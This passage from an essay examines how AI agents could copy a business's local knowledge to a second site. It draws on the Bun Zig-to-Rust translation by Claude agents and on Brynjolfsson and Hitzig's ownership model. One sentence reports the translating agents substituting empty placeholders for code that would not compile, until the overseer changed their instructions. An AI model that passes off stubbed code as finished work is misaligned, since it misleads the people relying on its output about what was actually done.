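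This is a strong objection to the calculation with 40 dependencies. If 30 of them are in the files, a snapshot will almost certainly reproduce those. If each of the other ten has a 95% chance of surviving, the copied site has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of having what it needs, even if it needs every one.

Agents can also work out from the files what nobody wrote down. Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, consisted of 535,496 lines in the programming language Zig. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator used up to 64 copies of Claude at once to move it to another language, Rust, in 11 days. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

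The hardest knowledge to transfer was about memory. Programmers have to release memory themselves in Zig, so they need to know how long the program will use each piece of data. Much of this was not written down anywhere in Bun, but Rust requires it in the code. So Sumner had agents go through every file, trace each piece of data and propose how long it should last. Two more agents checked the difficult cases for mistakes. The results went into a shared file for the agents that did the translation.

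Sumner then used Bun's tests to check whether the new version worked. The tests contain more than a million individual checks and are written in a third language, so he could run them on both the old version and the new one. He adopted the new version once it passed every test on six platforms, with none skipped or deleted.

Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun, so he has an interest in telling the story favorably. But he also lists 19 things that the new version broke. Most of them came from code that looked the same in both languages but did something different. For example, programmers use assertions to check that something is true. Bun's Zig code always ran them, but the finished Rust program skipped some of them to save time. One of the skipped assertions also added a file to a list, so the program stopped adding it. The agents had copied the line correctly, but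 it behaved differently in Rust.

The Bun translation is good evidence that agents can recover unrecorded knowledge from code, but it was a favorable case because Sumner, who had started the project, was there the whole time. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to convert the code before the translation began, and he watched the agents on most of the 11 days. He changed their instructions once when they were undoing each other's work, and again when they were substituting empty placeholders for code that would not compile. His account is therefore much better evidence of what agents can do with an expert than of what they could do after the expert had left.

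The science kit company could build a similar test by giving its Australian agents last year's American requests and comparing their answers with the old ones. This would catch a broken tool or a missing file, but not the note about early September, because following the note leads to the right answer for every American request. Bun was supposed to do the same things in Rust as in Zig, but the Australian site has to do some things differently, and the American records don't show which.

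### Who should control the second site?

If AI makes local knowledge easy to move, companies may also want to move decisions to headquarters. Hayek (1945) argued that no central planner could run an economy because people on the spot have so much of the useful knowledge, such as a shipper who knows of a half-empty truck. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, reply that AI can turn much of this knowledge into data and model weights, which a company can store centrally and copy. They also built a mathematical model of who should own a firm's local sites once this has happened.

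The model has a headquarters and two local managers, each with a site. Contracts cannot cover every situation, so the owner of a site decides what happens when something unforeseen comes up. Each of the three chooses how much effort to put into the business, knowing that they will later bargain over the proceeds. A manager who owns a site can threaten to run it alone, and so gets a larger return on effort. Two numbers decide which arrangement is better:

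- **λ** is how many times more valuable a manager's extra effort becomes when headquarters controls both sites instead of only that manager's. If coordination brings nothing, λ is 1. (It has nothing to do with the λ for forgetting in the pizza stores.)
- **α** is the share of the value of that effort, between 0 and 1, that the manager would still get by running the site without headquarters.

The parties divide the proceeds by a rule called the Shapley value, which gives each of them the average of what they add over all the orders in which the three could join. There are six such orders, and the managers can work with each other only through headquarters. In three of the six, a given manager joins before headquarters does and so is on their own. In one, the manager joins headquarters before the other manager arrives. In the remaining two, the manager joins last, and the value of the effort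 is then the same whoever owns the sites, so it drops out of the comparison. Let v be the value of the manager's extra effort when working with headquarters and only one site. What remains of the manager's reward for that effort is:

- if headquarters owns both sites: λv/6
- if the managers own their sites: v/6 + αv/2

The reward is larger under central ownership if λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, which is the same as

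λ > 1 + 3α

Headquarters also has at least as much reason to make an effort when it owns the sites, so if the condition holds, central ownership produces more in total. If the Australian manager could get 20% of the value alone, coordination would have to make the manager's effort more than 1.6 times as valuable to meet the condition. If the manager could get nothing alone, any gain from coordination would be enough. Central ownership can be better even when the condition fails, for example when headquarters' own effort is especially valuable.

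The condition applies only if headquarters can get hold of the local knowledge. When it can't, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig assume that a site is worthless without its manager. Headquarters then gains nothing by owning the site, and ownership still gives the manager a reason to work harder, so local ownership is better. This is Hayek's conclusion, and AI overturns it in the model by making the knowledge something headquarters can own.

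Another version of the model includes the limits on how much information headquarters can handle. If it can handle only K of N sites, and the sites are alike, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With ten sites and an α of 0.2, λ has to exceed about 2.5 if headquarters can handle five of the sites, but only about 1.24 if it can handle all ten. AI that can read more information at once therefore also strengthens the case for central control.

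The model gives a clear account of what would follow if AI could move local knowledge to headquarters, but it assumes that AI can. It also treats each site's knowledge as a single thing that headquarters either has or lacks. At the Australian site, headquarters is more likely to know 35 of the 40 things it needs to know and be unaware of the other five. If headquarters then takes control, it may overrule the only person who knows about those five.

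Brynjolfsson and Hitzig themselves list several forces that favor local control:

- People may still do better with rare cases, because an AI model has few examples to learn from.
- Some decisions can't wait for a distant computer. A signal can take about 20 minutes to reach Mars, and the reply takes as long again, so a rover there has to act by itself.
- Contracts between AI agents will also leave gaps, and an agent on the spot may need the authority to deal with what they leave out.
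- Privacy laws may stop a company from pooling its data, and licensing rules may require a human physician or engineer.
- People may simply want a human judge, coach or therapist.

They expect most of these forces to weaken as AI improves and decisions to become much more centralized, though perhaps not steadily. That seems plausible for rare cases, since models keep improving and companies keep collecting examples. It is less convincing for the law and people's preferences, because a better model doesn't change who has a medical license.

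### What a snapshot cannot hold

Copying a contract as part of a snapshot does not make the new site a party to it. The American site's files include an agreement with its bank, but that agreement gives an Australian subsidiary no right to issue refunds, however good its agents are. The subsidiary also has to follow Australian consumer law, even if the copied refund policy conflicts with it. A second site in the next American state would keep far more, because the same company could use the same bank and much of the same law would apply. How much stays behind therefore depends partly on the distance between the two sites and on how much their legal circumstances differ.

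Relationships are harder to replace, because the other person has to take part. Suppose a dispatcher at the American warehouse will hold a truck for 20 minutes because one of the reviewers once drove over with some missing labels. The agents may have a note that the warehouse will hold a truck if they ask, but a copy in Australia that followed the note would be asking a stranger for a favor. A second site that used the same warehouse would have a different problem, because a dispatcher who gladly holds one truck a week may refuse to hold two. The surgeons and analysts who changed workplaces also left their colleagues behind, but they stopped asking them for help. When an agent is copied, the original stays and keeps asking for favors.

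The physical plant also stays behind. The agents can learn the layout of the American warehouse from its files, but the Australian one still needs forklifts, shelves and kits to put on them. The workers at the old Fogbank plant depended on an impurity in a raw material, and no copy of their files would have contained it. A company can build a second warehouse, perhaps a better one, but this will take months, and the agents' knowledge of where things are will not apply there.

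Even a perfect snapshot starts going out of date immediately. If 2% of the agents' notes became wrong each week and nobody corrected them, only about 59% would still be right after half a year. A company can avoid this by keeping its sites connected. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe how Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, so that managers there could see each store's sales as they happened. The science kit company could likewise give both sites a shared memory and label each note with the place where it applies. But the agents would learn only what someone records. If a flooded road outside Brisbane delays deliveries and only the driver knows, the agents will keep promising schools their kits by Thursday.
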